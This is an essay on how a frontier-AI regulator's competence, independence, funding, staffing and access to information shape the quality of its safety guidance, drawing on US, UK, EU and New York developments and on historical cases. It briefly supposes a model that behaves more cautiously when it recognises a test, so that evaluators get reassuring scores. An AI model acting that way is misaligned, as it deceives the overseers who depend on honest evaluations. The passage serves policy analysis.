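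A good regulator might approve a safe model in a week and recognise a dangerous one 90% of the time. With this regulator, the broad law causes 79 product-weeks of delay, about a year and a half, and has a 90% chance of stopping one more dangerous model. A poor regulator might take six months to approve each safe model and recognise a dangerous one only 20% of the time. The broad law then causes almost 40 product-years of delay for a 20% chance of stopping the extra model. People who accept all of these figures could still disagree about the law because they expect different regulators.

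They might also disagree about the stakes. Someone who thinks the extra model could kill a million people may accept 40 years of delay for a 20% chance of stopping it, while someone who thinks such a model is very unlikely to exist will see little benefit in the delay.

Voluntary guidance is less of a burden because nobody has to wait for approval. But with a wider scope, companies would spend time on advice meant for more dangerous systems, and the agency would have to divide its staff among 100 models instead of 20. If nobody knows how good an agency will be, it seems sensible to start with the largest developers and let the legislature widen the scope later.

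### One federal centre under three names

The United States already has a small government body that tests frontier models and develops guidance, and its history suggests that Ball was right to worry about politics. President Joe Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Congress had not defined the institute's purpose in law, so a later administration could change it without new legislation.

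In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre was still meant to evaluate dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but Lutnick also gave it the commercial aim of helping to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

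The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. Developers cannot learn from unpublished findings, and outside researchers cannot check whether the government's advice follows from its tests.

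In the autumn the centre took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's contact with the White House had become closer. Two anonymous former officials said its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The AP report gave no example of this, and the halt in publications seems to have come before the new arrangement, so the two may be unrelated.

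There is a reasonable case for closer ties. Some people think they could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, as the Associated Press noted. Speed also matters, because testers who discover that a model can break into power stations need to reach someone who can act that day, and the President has more influence over AI companies than the head of NIST does. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under four officials to coordinate AI policy. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, so it may depend on the expertise of bodies such as the centre.

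But the White House could have all of these benefits without any control over the centre's conclusions. A statute could require the centre to send its findings to the President and Congress on the same day, and to publish a version without sensitive details by a fixed deadline. Officials would then hear about dangers quickly but find it harder to suppress the findings.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would establish the centre by statute, under a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. A future administration could not then abolish the centre without Congress, but it could still choose a director who shared its views. Unless the law also limited dismissal of the director, it would not prevent a repeat of April 2026.

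### Industry money and the body that Hassabis proposed

A regulator can also drift towards serving the industry it regulates, which is known as capture. This can happen without bribery. The regulator's staff may rely on companies for information and future jobs, and companies have more reason than the public to follow the regulator's work in detail. The risk is greater if the industry controls the regulator's funding.

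Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body on 14 July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release models in the United States.

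The proposal is attractive because the industry has the money and much of the expertise, and a shared body would give competitors a common test. The three authors, who include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, thought the FINRA model could be reasonable. They worried more about its funding, which they compared to the system in which companies pay the agencies that rate their debt. That system damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but the authors noted a concern that even public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

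Their remedy was to divide the work into three parts with different sources of money:

- **Safety specifications**, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, would receive no money from AI companies.
- **Shared testing tools** could use industry money, since every evaluator would use the same tools.
- **Evaluations** of the models would be the job of institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as a partnership between the research organisation RAND and a civil-rights group.

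This division makes sense because a company's money is most dangerous when it can influence what counts as a pass. A company gains little control over the result by paying for a faster testing computer, but it could gain a good deal by paying the people who decide how many dangerous answers a model may give.

The authors also wanted multiyear agreements that tied companies' funding to access for evaluators, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. Compulsory fees offer similar protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a nuclear operator cannot stop paying because it dislikes an inspection. SB 1047's division would also have relied on compulsory fees. Such fees are safer than voluntary funding, although companies could still lobby legislators to lower them.

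Some of the authors' other advice would make a narrow mandate harder to keep. They wanted the body to evaluate effects on privacy and other rights, and to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They argued that people would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They may be right, but the body would then take on some of the subjects that Ball feared would distract a catastrophe regulator. Giving each subject its own budget and staff would reduce this conflict.

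Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The administration has not yet adopted it, and the September accord instead left each company to hire its own auditor. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might still permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The timetable the companies agreed in December did not include such an organisation.

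Companies can also influence a regulator before it exists, by helping to write its mandate. In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Developers know which requirements are workable, so a company's participation does not make a bill bad, but legislators should be especially careful about clauses that limit the regulator's power over the company that proposed them.

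### Two older agencies with conflicting interests

A regulator's safety work can compete with its other aims, as it did at the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior. From 1982 the agency leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated the safety of drilling. The revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2008. Stricter safety rules could slow drilling and so reduce the revenue the agency collected.

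On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. Shortly before the explosion, the crew ran a pressure test to check that cement had sealed the well, and wrongly concluded that it had. The national commission on the disaster found that neither federal regulations nor written industry standards required this test or explained how to interpret it. Good guidance on the test might have prevented the accident.

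The commission reported in 2011 that the agency's revenue role had come to dominate its safety role. It also found that the agency lacked technical expertise and had relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. Those standards tended to reflect what all the institute's members could accept rather than the best practice among them. The commission also found serious management failures at the companies involved, so the conflict of interest was not the only cause. But the government considered the conflict important enough to split the agency into three, with separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

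The AI companies that signed the accord have agreed to develop standards together, so they could repeat the petroleum institute's mistake. If six developers must all accept a standard, the least careful one has a strong influence on it.

NIST's failure with a cryptographic standard called Dual_EC_DRBG was different, because the conflict came from another agency. NIST published the standard, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped develop, in 2006 as one of several approved ways to generate the random numbers that keep encrypted messages secret. The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones, and a hidden weakness in a popular standard would help it spy.

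The possible weakness was mathematical. The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step it has a secret number *s*. It releases most of the digits of *s* × *Q* as its random output, and it uses *s* × *P* to produce the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *d* × *Q*. They can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and for the correct one they can calculate:

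*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

This gives them the next secret number and therefore all later output. For anyone who does not know *d*, finding it is practically impossible.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the method in its standard. In 2013, newspapers reported on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden that suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. NIST then advised people to stop using it and removed it from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knew *d*, but it had the opportunity and a motive.

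Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST had too little expertise to challenge the NSA's advice confidently. In 2014, an outside committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be prepared to reject that advice. An AI regulator will face a similar difficulty, because intelligence agencies know a lot about biological weapons and cyberattacks but may want to use the most capable models themselves. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a small group with security clearances could use secret intelligence to improve the tests, without the government writing them.

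A company that switched from another approved method to Dual_EC_DRBG would have become less secure by following official advice. The episode therefore also counts against the defenders' assumption that bad guidance achieves nothing.

### New York's law and the federal bills

New York has gone further than California in giving an agency responsibility for frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this approach as an emerging consensus in frontier AI regulation.

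The amended law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee large developers and report on them each year. The governor appoints the department's head with the consent of the state Senate. Because the law mainly concerns disclosure, the office has a narrower job than the Frontier Model Division would have had, and less opportunity to give advice about precautions, whether good or bad.

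Some campaigners want the federal government to do much more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a law under which the government, not companies, would set binding safety standards. Two proposals from late 2026 move in that direction.

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. He said in his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that it would provide oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress should not rely on companies to regulate themselves, and had praised the idea of independent monitors inside them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, a developer would need the government's approval before releasing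 an advanced model.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. A release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. According to the Transformer analysis, the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the details may change.

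| | RAISE Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, in force from January 2027 | Bill in the US Senate | Discussion draft in the US House |
| Regulator | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services | New regulator in the US Commerce Department | New regulator in the US Commerce Department |
| Power over a dangerous model | No approval or licensing before release | Approval required before release | Emergency power to stop it |
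| Stronger state laws | Not applicable | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The federal proposals would give a regulator far more discretion than New York has. A regulator with good judgement could stop a catastrophe that a disclosure law would only document, but one with poor judgement could delay useful models or approve dangerous ones, and developers might treat approval as proof that they had done enough. The regulator's quality would matter less in ordinary cases under the SAFE AI Act's emergency power, because most models would never trigger it.

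Both proposals would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The department already houses CAISSI, so the regulator and CAISSI could easily share staff and test results. But the department's business mission would also create a conflict between safety and competitiveness, similar to the conflict between safety and revenue at the Minerals Management Service. To reduce this conflict, Congress could make safety the regulator's overriding aim, require it to publish its findings, and limit the Commerce Secretary's power to dismiss its head.

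State laws would provide some protection if the federal regulator became weak. In July 2025, the Senate rejected one attempt to remove them, voting 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jacobs has called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so New York's office could keep asking developers for information even if a future president told the federal regulator to stop.

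## Who the regulator can hire

The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would give federal officials wide discretion over frontier models, so a lot would depend on who those officials were. Defenders of SB 1047 answered fears of bad guidance by pointing to recruitment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Competent Bureaucracy* (2026) similarly argues that, in government generally, laws become "merely expressions of intent" if agencies are not competent.

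The defenders assumed that better officials would write much better guidance and that a government could hire them. There is good evidence from other areas of government that officials differ a lot in how well they do the same job. Recruiting the best ones is harder in AI, because many of the people a regulator needs already have well-paid jobs at the companies it would regulate.

### The skills that guidance requires

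A regulator needs several kinds of expert to tell developers how to check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A biologist has to identify the steps that are hard enough for a model's help to matter, since a test of textbook facts would reveal little. A specialist in model evaluation turns those steps into a test and checks that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than poor prompts. A risk analyst works out what score should count as dangerous. If a model reaches that score, a security specialist has to know how to protect it from theft. A lawyer then words the guidance so that companies can tell whether they have followed it and courts do not read more into it than the agency intended.

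A mistake by one of the regulator's specialists can spoil the work of the others. If a biologist asks the right questions but the evaluation is poor, developers may release a dangerous model because it passed the official test. An agency with four excellent specialists and one vacancy could therefore write much worse guidance than its average talent would suggest.

The risk analyst may have the hardest job. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The analyst would have to estimate the chance that a model contributes to mass deaths and compare it with, for example, the value of faster drug research, which no profession trains people to do.

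For some dangers, nobody has the expertise yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) pointed out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control over a model, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. A regulator therefore cannot hire people already trained in a standard method. It would need researchers who could invent one, and they might fail. This lack of methods supports Anthropic's 2024 view that the missing science was a problem in itself. Good researchers would at least know that a test was unreliable and warn developers not to depend on it.

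### Evidence from 16 million purchases

The clearest measurement of how much officials matter comes from purchases of ordinary supplies. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) covers 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies from 2011 to 2016. Each hospital, school or ministry in Russia buys its own goods, and a procurement officer helps by drawing up the specification and maximum price for an auction. For standard goods, the officer's job is to pay as little as possible within the rules, so performance is fairly easy to compare. The researchers used the text of the contracts to group nearly identical goods, and found very similar results for medicines, which vary little in quality.

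They then had to separate the effect of a good officer from the effect of a good employer. They could do this because many officers worked with several organisations and many organisations with several officers. Suppose a hospital's price for the same box of gloves falls from 100 roubles to 90 when it changes officer. If other hospitals also start paying less when they work with the new officer, the officer is probably the reason.

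Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, with each accounting for about half. They also explained 24% of the variation in spending quality, which the study measured by problems such as delays and cost overruns. Buyers who paid low prices tended to have fewer of these problems, so their low prices did not simply reflect lower quality. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as those at the 75th percentile, Russia would have spent about 12% less, saving around $10 billion a year.

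These are large differences between people who work under the same national law, and they support the defenders' view that staff matter. But the organisation mattered about as much as the individual, so hiring excellent people into a badly run office would address only part of the problem.

The 39% figure does not apply to safety guidance because the tasks are too different. A procurement officer learns the price as soon as the auction ends, while someone who writes a bioweapons test may never know whether it prevented an attack. This makes it much harder for an AI agency to identify and promote its good staff. The study also only compares officials with each other, so it does not show whether the best of them are good enough. If none of the applicants to the Frontier Model Division had understood frontier models, hiring the best one would have achieved little.

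Best and colleagues also found that the right policy depends on the quality of the staff. To encourage domestic manufacturers, Russia paid winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid, for certain goods and parts of the year. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied this rule, but by only 0.7% for the most effective quarter, and some of the best officials paid more. Weak officials had been attracting few bidders, so the extra local firms greatly increased competition. Strong officials already had plenty of bidders, and the rule put off some of the foreign ones.

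A legislature that expects its AI regulator to be weak might restrict the agency to subjects with fairly settled methods, such as protecting model files from theft, or require outside experts to review each draft of its guidance. The same limits would waste a strong agency's time and prevent it from giving useful advice. Changing the mandate may also be quicker than improving the staff, a point the researchers made about public policy in general.

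### Political appointees and career managers

The head of an agency influences whom it hires and what they work on. David Lewis, a political scientist, compared US federal programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, using scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a questionnaire that George W. Bush's budget office introduced in 2002. Programmes were scored from 0 to 100 on their purpose, planning, management and results, with results counting for half the total.

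Lewis (2007) found in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* that programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs got systematically lower scores than those under career managers. The appointees tended to have more education and more varied careers, but the career managers had more experience of the bureau and stayed longer, which Lewis thought explained the gap.

Why someone is appointed also seems to matter. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2012) studied 1,016 programmes and found that those run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career executives. They acknowledged that such appointments give presidents political capital and arguably improve accountability.

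A president might send appointees to programmes already in trouble, which would explain the low scores. Appointees might also want a programme to fail because the president opposes it. Lewis discussed both possibilities, along with missing data, in a web appendix to the 2007 article. The budget office that gave the scores also worked for the president who chose the appointees, so any favouritism would probably have made the gap look smaller than it was.

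A high score mainly reflects clear goals, sound management and evidence of results, so a programme could score well while recommending a poor test for dangerous models. Long experience in a bureau may also be worth less in AI, where an outsider who trained a frontier model last year could know more than a manager with 20 years at NIST. But an agency still needs somebody who knows how to hire, set priorities and get a document through government review. A director who leaves within months, as two did at the US centre in 2026, can do little of this.

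### When officials cannot carry out their intentions

Legislatures delegate decisions to agencies because officials know more about the subject. Economists and political scientists who model delegation usually worry that officials will use this knowledge for their own ends. In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, Huber and McCarty (2004) instead studied the risk that officials will fail to do what they intend.

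In a simplified version of their model, an official aims for a policy *a*, but the result is *a* + *e*, where *e* is a random error that averages zero. Low capacity means that the errors are large. If the legislature wants the result to be *t* and its loss is the square of any deviation, its expected loss is:

(*a* − *t*)² + the variance of *e*

The first term comes from disagreement, and an official who shares the legislature's aims removes it by choosing *a* = *t*. The variance remains even when the official is loyal. If having no guidance would give the legislature a loss of 10 on this scale, a loyal agency with an error variance of 4 would be better than no guidance, but an equally loyal one with a variance of 15 would be worse.

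Incompetence also makes officials harder to control. Suppose a law tells an agency to recommend tests that take developers between four and eight weeks, and penalises the official in charge if they do not. The official dislikes delay and would prefer three weeks. A skilled official can predict exactly how long the tests will take, so aiming for three weeks is certain to break the law and aiming for four is certain to comply. An unskilled official's tests might take up to three weeks more or less than planned, with every duration in that range equally likely. This official has a one-in-three chance of complying when aiming for three weeks, one in two when aiming for four, and still only two in three when aiming for six, the middle of the legal range.

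Both officials give up something they want by moving from three weeks to four, but the move raises the skilled one's compliance by 100 percentage points and the unskilled one's by only 17. The unskilled official may therefore decide that obeying the law isn't worth the effort. Huber and McCarty concluded from this that the usual principles of delegation don't hold when capacity is low. So a carefully worded mandate with penalties for ignoring it may do little to improve an AI regulator's guidance if its staff don't understand the models.

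Huber and McCarty also concluded that politicians with a weak bureaucracy can become trapped, because they have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or institutions such as the courts. The same could happen in AI policy. If a small federal office produces little useful guidance, Congress may see no reason to give it more money, and without it the office cannot hire people who would write better guidance.

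The trap is avoidable. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would put the US centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News reported that OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

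### Budgets and staff in Washington, London and Brussels

The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the same ABC News story. That puts the UK budget at around $80 million. Suppose each employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space. The US centre could then employ 40 people if it spent nothing on computing power, laboratory work or outside experts, and 20 if it spent half its budget on them. The UK institute could employ 160 people and still have $40 million left.

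The UK institute had built a technical staff of more than 100 by 2025. That year it advertised its most senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. Most US federal employees on the standard pay scale could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025. Anthropic was then advertising research jobs with salaries above $300,000, not counting any shares in the company.

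Some people accept the lower pay because they care about the work or want to influence policy. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK institute and became its chief scientist. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, took a senior post at the American centre. But an office that relies on a few such people is fragile. Christiano had left the centre by late July 2026, around the time its director resigned.

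The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers than the American centre. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, evaluate their models and request access to them. Companies that do not comply risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office advertised its first specialist technology jobs in 2024 as fixed-term contracts open only to EU citizens, which excluded most of the people who work for American and British AI companies.

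The European unit has 36 people, or about seven for each of the roughly five frontier labs that Khan counts. Seven good specialists could read a developer's safety framework carefully and ask probing questions about it. But the unit would struggle if three companies released new models in the same month, and it would also need some of its staff to improve its general advice.

A law that assumes more staff than the agency has can have serious consequences. OpenAI's June proposal would require the American centre to evaluate a model before release, but Khan noted that the developer could release it anyway if the centre missed a deadline. An understaffed centre would miss more deadlines, so developers could release more models before their evaluations were finished.

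### The FRONTIER Act's new office

The FRONTIER Act shows how easily a legislature can create this kind of mismatch. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it in July 2026. The bill would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It creates the post in a single line of its definitions section, which says that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary.

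Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of regulations:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- rules for licensing and overseeing independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would assess the largest developers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger extra duties.

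These would be binding rules, but writing them takes the same skills as writing guidance. The bill also requires the normal federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing the final rule. If the Secretary took 60 days to choose the Under Secretary and the public had 60 days to comment, only 60 days would remain for hiring staff, drafting all three sets of rules and revising them.

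An earlier version would have given the regulator more resources. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft, would have put the existing centre into law and given the Secretary three months from then to appoint its director. It would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's current budget, and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. Assuming $250,000 per employee again, half of each year's money would pay for 200 people.

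The centre would have spent only part of this on preventing catastrophes. The June draft gave the director at least 17 duties, including labelling AI-generated content and studying how foreign competitors adopt AI. Even so, a tenth of the money would have matched the centre's current budget.

The July bill did not mention the centre. It authorised no appropriations for the new office, gave it no special hiring authority and allowed it to charge only narrow fees. Congress could have funded the office in a separate law, and the Commerce Department could have lent it staff from the centre. But the Under Secretary would have started the 180 days with no guarantee of money or staff, and good candidates might have been reluctant to leave secure jobs for an office without a budget.

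The bill would have shifted some of the technical work to the verification organisations, which are private and so could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan describing its tests and the technical qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that "every element" of the plan was adequate. Judging that properly requires being able to tell a good test from a bad one, so although the agency would need fewer experts, they would have to be just as good. The bill also allowed expert panels to advise on licences, which would fill some of the gaps in expertise cheaply.

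Other under secretaries of commerce must be nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, which can take months. A secretary acting alone could fill the post quickly, but senators would have no public hearing in which to ask whether the candidate understood frontier AI. If the results of Gallo and Lewis apply here, the greatest danger is that the secretary picks somebody as a reward for campaign work. The bill could reduce this danger by requiring experience in AI research or in regulating another hazardous technology.

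Trahan has since revised the bill. Her office published a summary on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The newsletter Transformer reported in December that the revised bill would set no binding federal safety standards, but would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator with fewer standards to write would be under less pressure at the start. It would still need specialists to test models and judge which were dangerous enough to block, and either blocking a safe model or allowing a dangerous one could do serious harm.

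### Hiring from the companies it regulates

The quickest way for a regulator to get people who understand frontier models is to hire them from frontier developers. Khan wrote that the government lacks the developers' talent, their latest methods and access to their models, and that OpenAI wants the centre to develop its methods with the companies. Khan thought the government could acquire what it lacked and evaluate models on its own, so working with the companies would be a choice made for speed. The drawback is that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology.

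Researchers have studied the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and industry, in both directions. William Gormley's *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis at the FCC* (1979) examined votes at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, and found that commissioners who had worked in broadcasting were more likely to side with the industry. Their political party predicted their votes better, however. Only a handful of commissioners sat at a time, so this is weak evidence about regulators in general.

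There is more evidence about officials who leave for industry. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, and the extra patents tended to be lower quality.

Among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, the prospect of a job at a private law firm generally went with tougher enforcement, apparently because a lawyer who wins difficult cases looks more valuable to employers. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, which followed the careers of 336 of these lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They also found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

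A patent applicant benefits when an examiner is lenient, and few outsiders will notice one weak patent. But a government lawyer's performance in court is public, and a law firm may want to hire someone who has beaten it. An official who writes AI guidance could be in either position. A clever test for deception might impress a developer that cares about safety, but an official who hopes to work there may hesitate to recommend something that would delay its next model by two months. If the agency publishes the reasons for its recommendations, outside researchers can spot unexplained leniency, and good work is more likely to help the official's career.

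Regulators usually handle conflicts of interest by keeping staff away from decisions about their former employers. This works well enough for inspections, since if six of the 36 people in the European unit had come from one developer, the other 30 could evaluate its models. It is less effective for guidance, which applies to every developer. A former employee of one company may sincerely believe that its way of testing for bioweapons skills is the best, and guidance based on that method would save the company money and force its competitors to change. An agency can reduce this bias by having staff from several companies, and some who have never worked for any of them, review each recommendation.

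Shares create a more direct conflict of interest, because many AI researchers own shares in their employers and federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. A new recruit may therefore have to sell the shares or stay out of most of the agency's work. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also required outside verification organisations to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and it barred auditors from having a financial interest in the developer they audited.

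The bill also called for auditors with experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, many of whom have worked for a developer. If regulators took independence to mean that no staff member had ever worked for an AI company, they would exclude much of the expertise they were looking for. A ban on current shareholdings would exclude far fewer people and still prevent officials from profiting from their own advice.

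## Access to models, tests and incident reports

An agency with excellent, independent staff can still give poor advice if they lack important information that a company has. Suppose a developer discovers that its model behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test. Agency staff who don't know this might recommend a standard test that any model would recognise, and developers that followed the advice would get reassuring scores from dangerous models.

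Developers know more about their models than a regulator does, a gap economists call information asymmetry. The regulator can narrow it by reading developers' documents, testing their models, receiving incident reports and comparing companies, but companies can keep important information out of each of these sources.

### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have far more experience than any AI agency, but they still misjudged the Boeing 737 MAX when they certified it, because they lacked information. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

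Boeing had described MCAS to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) when the software could move part of the tail by only 0.6 degrees and worked only at high speed. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators they did not.

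The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its September 2020 final report that Boeing had also failed to share the result of a 2012 simulator test. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the outcome catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

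After the first crash, the FAA issued guidance telling pilots to use an existing emergency procedure, but its directive did not mention MCAS. According to the House committee, the agency estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. The FAA knew about the danger by then, so its failure was partly due to poor judgement.

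Boeing's engineers could have explained how MCAS worked, but AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. Even full access will not give a regulator knowledge that the company lacks.

### Developers' documents

Developers hold the most detailed evidence about their models, including test results, training records and candid assessments by staff. They also write the frameworks and risk summaries that SB 53 requires. In the United States, sharing anything more with outsiders is mostly voluntary.

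The fullest voluntary disclosure so far was to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because a company that uses its models to help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before a regulator has revised its guidance.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access Anthropic gave METR from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

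Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three would not have surprised them. The public cannot properly check this conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

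METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But the results of the main benchmark analysis that they can see range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

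A regulator with only the published version could warn developers that research was accelerating, but it would also struggle to tell them which internal measurements to watch, because much of the relevant evidence is confidential.

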